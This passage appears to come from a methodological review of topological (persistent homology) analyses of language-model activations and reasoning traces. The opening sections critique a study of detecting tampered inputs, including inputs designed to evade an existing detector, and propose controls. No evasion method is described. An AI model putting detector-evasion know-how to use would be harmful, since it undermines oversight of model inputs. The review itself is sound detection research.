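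Fay and colleagues did compare random halves of the same condition on another statistic, which measures how evenly neighbouring activations spread across directions. They found almost no difference, which rules out sampling noise for that statistic. But random halves have the same mix of topics and prompt lengths, so this comparison doesn't measure how much an ordinary difference in content would matter.

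A second comparison has a related problem. It uses two models, each fine-tuned to run in either an altered or an unaltered state, and 3,347 questions. These questions cannot yield 4,096 distinct activations, so the subsamples must either contain repeats or be smaller.

### What "topological compression" describes

Fay and colleagues interpret their result as topological compression. Tampered inputs give fewer loops, which form at larger scales and last longer, while normal inputs give many small loops of similar length. The name can mislead because tampering shortens the list of topological features but spreads out the cloud of activations.

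The most informative number at every layer of Mistral 7B was the mean H0 death. H0 deaths are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, so their mean measures how far apart neighbouring activations lie. It was also the only part of the signature that held without exception across the six models. The difference in the number of loops was reversed in the last layer of Phi-3-mini and had no consistent direction in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the difference in the length of the loops was reversed in the last layer of Mixtral.

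Much of the change in H1 could also come from spacing. In the last layer of Mistral 7B, loops from tampered inputs were born 14.7 later on average, died 15.1 later and lasted 0.32 longer. If a typical loop dies at a scale about 2% larger than its birth, enlarging the whole cloud would produce almost exactly these shifts. There were also 166 fewer loops, which enlargement cannot explain. However, a cloud that varies in fewer directions could have fewer accidental loops, even if no particular loop has a meaning.

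The fine-tuned models are a harder test of a shared signature. In Llama 3 8B, loops formed later in the altered state at every layer, as expected from the signature. In Mistral 7B, the difference changed sign by the middle layer, and in the last layer loops formed 14.6 earlier in the altered state. The classifier was still perfect at every layer because it can use a difference in either direction, so a perfect score does not depend on compression.

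Fay and colleagues also tested inputs from a separate collection that people had designed to evade an existing detector. They used one layer of Mistral 7B and 100 normal inputs for comparison.

| Quantity | Normal | Tampered |
|---|---|---|
| Number of H0 bars | 64 | 50 |
| Mean H0 death | 55.4 | 51.7 |
| Median H0 death | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Number of loops | 12 | 4 |
| Median birth of a loop | 69.4 | 84.9 |

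The mean H0 death moved in the wrong direction. The researchers attribute this to a few activations that lie very close together, and rely on the median instead. A bigger concern is that the number of H0 bars differs, which implies that the two clouds had different numbers of distinct points. A smaller sample from the same distribution usually has fewer loops and wider spacing, so some of the apparent compression may come from the difference in sample size.

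### Do barcodes explain the difference?

Fay and colleagues accept that linear methods separate the two conditions well, and they don't base their argument on accuracy. They argue that the barcode summaries complement linear methods by showing how the two clouds differ geometrically, which a linear classifier cannot do. They add that barcodes don't depend on a model's coordinates, so they can be used to compare models of different width.

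The argument is reasonable, since a direction in activation space does not describe spacing. But if the explanation is that tampered activations lie farther apart, the average distance between them would show this with much less computation. Fay and colleagues computed a similar statistic, the mean cosine distance between the changes in activations relative to a baseline. This distance was larger for tampered inputs in the deeper layers of most models. Cosine distance ignores length, so larger activations cannot fully explain the spread. They did not give the classifier this or any other distance statistic for comparison.

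They also caution that the prominence of H0 does not make loops irrelevant, because H0 deaths and H1 births are strongly correlated. The same correlation makes it hard to tell whether loops contribute anything of their own. To show that they do, a researcher would have to hold the spacing between points fixed and check whether loops still distinguish the conditions.

Another of their analyses does build a point cloud from a single input. Each neuron becomes a point in the plane whose coordinates are its activations in one layer and the next. Most points lie near the diagonal, because consecutive layers are similar. In Mistral 7B, the total length of the H1 bars was greater for normal inputs in the early layers and smaller from around layer 12. There was no such reversal in Phi-3-mini. Shuffling the neurons in one of the layers removed the difference between conditions, so the difference depends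 on matching each neuron with itself. But shuffling also destroys the correlation between the layers, so a plain correlation coefficient might show the same difference.

### Barcodes of single prompts

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, avoid the set-level problem by computing one barcode per prompt. The points are the activations of the prompt's own tokens at one layer, after a projection to fewer dimensions. The aim is to recognise ill-posed questions, such as questions with several possible answers or with missing information. Seven numbers describe each barcode:

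- *H0.* The mean bar length, the entropy, and the share of the total length held by the five longest bars.
- *H1.* The total and maximum bar length, both divided by the cloud's diameter, the entropy, and whether there is any loop at all.

A logistic regression on these numbers distinguished clear from ambiguous questions with an average macro-F1 score of 78.6 across eight models. (Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each class, then averages over the classes. The maximum is 100.) A probe that used the seven most informative neurons scored 75.5, and the best method that asked the model directly scored 54.1. On a nine-way task of telling apart eight kinds of ill-posed question and well-posed ones, the regression scored 39.4, the neuron probe 36.6 and asking the model 35.8.

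None of these baselines uses distances alone or prompt length alone, and length could matter a great deal. If all H0 bars are equally long, the five longest make up 63% of the total length in a 9-token prompt and 25% in a 21-token prompt. In the two-way task, each ambiguous question has a clear version, which probably tends to be longer because it adds the missing detail.

On the two-way task, the barcode classifier scored between 78.0 and 79.3 for every model, although the models come from four families and range from 8 to 70 billion parameters. The neuron probe's scores ranged from 66.5 to 83.6 and were higher than the barcode classifier's for three of the eight models. The barcode classifier's steady scores could mean that all the models arrange the tokens alike, but they also give reason to suspect that the classifier relies on a property of the text that is the same for every model.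 Testing a classifier that receives only the number of tokens would help to decide between these explanations.

Jiang and colleagues support their approach with a theorem that two of the seven numbers separate the classes if the token clouds closely resemble certain reference shapes, in which questions with several answers form separate groups or a ring. The theorem assumes this resemblance, and whether real prompts have it is an empirical question.

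They also used the barcodes to steer the models towards asking for clarification. For each question, they found training questions with similar barcodes and moved the activations in a direction computed from those examples. This produced acceptable responses 51% of the time, compared with 27% for a method based on the neuron probe, which used one direction for all questions. The barcode method differs both in computing a separate direction for each question and in using topology to choose the similar questions. Comparing it with a method that chooses them by ordinary similarity between activations would isolate the effect of topology.

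### Barcodes of reasoning traces

Other studies apply the method to the text a model writes while solving a problem. Each point is a sentence embedding of one reasoning step, computed by a separate model, so the results concern the text and not the solver's activations.

Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Reasoning*, asked eight models to solve 180 competition mathematics problems. They scored each solution by how well its steps matched an expert's, and tried to predict this score from 28 barcode features, 25 of them distinct. The features explained 23.6% of the variance on average, against 6.4% for features of a graph built from the same steps. With 180 solutions, 25 random features would explain about 14% on average. The standard correction for this lowers the figures to 11.2% and 3.2%.

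This study has no length-only or distance-only baseline either, but its results give some evidence about both. The number of H0 bars, which equals the number of steps, was in a group of features with no significant effect, so length is probably not the main explanation. Two of the three clearest effects came from how the H0 deaths are distributed over scales, which a researcher could calculate from the spanning tree's edge lengths without persistent homology. The third came from loops. The expert-match score is itself an average similarity between embeddings, so quirks of the embedding model can affect both the predictor and the target. Tan and colleagues warn that a different embedding or distance can create or remove loops without any change in the reasoning.

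Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis*, compared loops with length as predictors of accuracy. They used three prompting methods, which organise the reasoning as a chain, a tree or a general graph. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 67% to 75.5% to 79% from chain to tree to graph, and the average number of loops rose from 0.08 to 0.27 to 0.70. Yet the number of loops predicted accuracy less well than the number of tokens or the time taken. The researchers also added an encoding of the chain, tree or graph to each point, so some of the difference between the barcodes reflects structure they put there themselves.

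### Tasks where persistent homology does well

Barcodes can outperform reasonable alternatives when the classes differ in a known geometric property. In the experiments on synthetic shapes described earlier, Turkeš and colleagues compared barcodes with a support vector machine and neural networks given the full matrix of distances between points, and with PointNet, a network designed for point clouds. The barcodes did better at counting holes, estimating curvature and recognising convex shapes, except that PointNet equalled them on one of the convexity tests.

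The distance-matrix baselines are closer to what the language model studies need, but they may be weak. Reordering the same points changes a distance matrix but not a barcode. Some of the barcodes' advantage could come from this property, which a sorted list of distances would share.

Some of these tasks don't require information about loops. For curvature, a classifier that used only the lengths of the H0 bars also did well, so the lengths of the spanning tree's edges contained most of the information it needed. Detecting convexity also needs only H0, although counting holes requires H1. Turkeš and colleagues proved that a shape is convex exactly when the filtration by distance from a line has a single H0 bar for every line, so a second bar for even one line shows that the shape is not convex.

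They also tested whether the classifier had learned convexity or only the shapes in its training data. They trained it on triangles, squares, pentagons, circles and dented versions of these, then tested it on randomly generated shapes, and also did the reverse. The barcodes outperformed the alternatives in both directions. Fay and colleagues trained a separate classifier for every model and layer, so their results include no such test.

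### Controls that would show a topological contribution

| Control | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Divide the inputs into training and test groups before drawing subsamples | Whether the difference holds for new inputs |
| Classify the same subsamples by mean nearest-neighbour distance, mean pairwise distance and total variance | Whether spacing is enough |
| Rescale every subsample to the same median distance | Whether the result depends on the overall size of the activations |
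| Replace each subsample with Gaussian points of the same covariance and classify again | Whether the spread in each direction is enough |
| Classify two collections of normal inputs from different sources | Whether ordinary differences in content give the same accuracy |
| Train on one source or model and test on another | Whether the conditions share a signature |

When every method scores 100%, these comparisons can't show whether topology adds anything, so the task has to be harder. A researcher could shrink the sets until the distance-only classifier is right about 80% of the time, which in the later layers would probably mean fewer than 100 activations per set. If adding the H1 numbers then improves accuracy on new inputs, and adding the H1 numbers of the matching Gaussian clouds does not, that is good evidence that the arrangement of the activations matters beyond their spacing and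 spread. For single prompts, the baseline should be a classifier that receives the number of tokens and the average distance between them.
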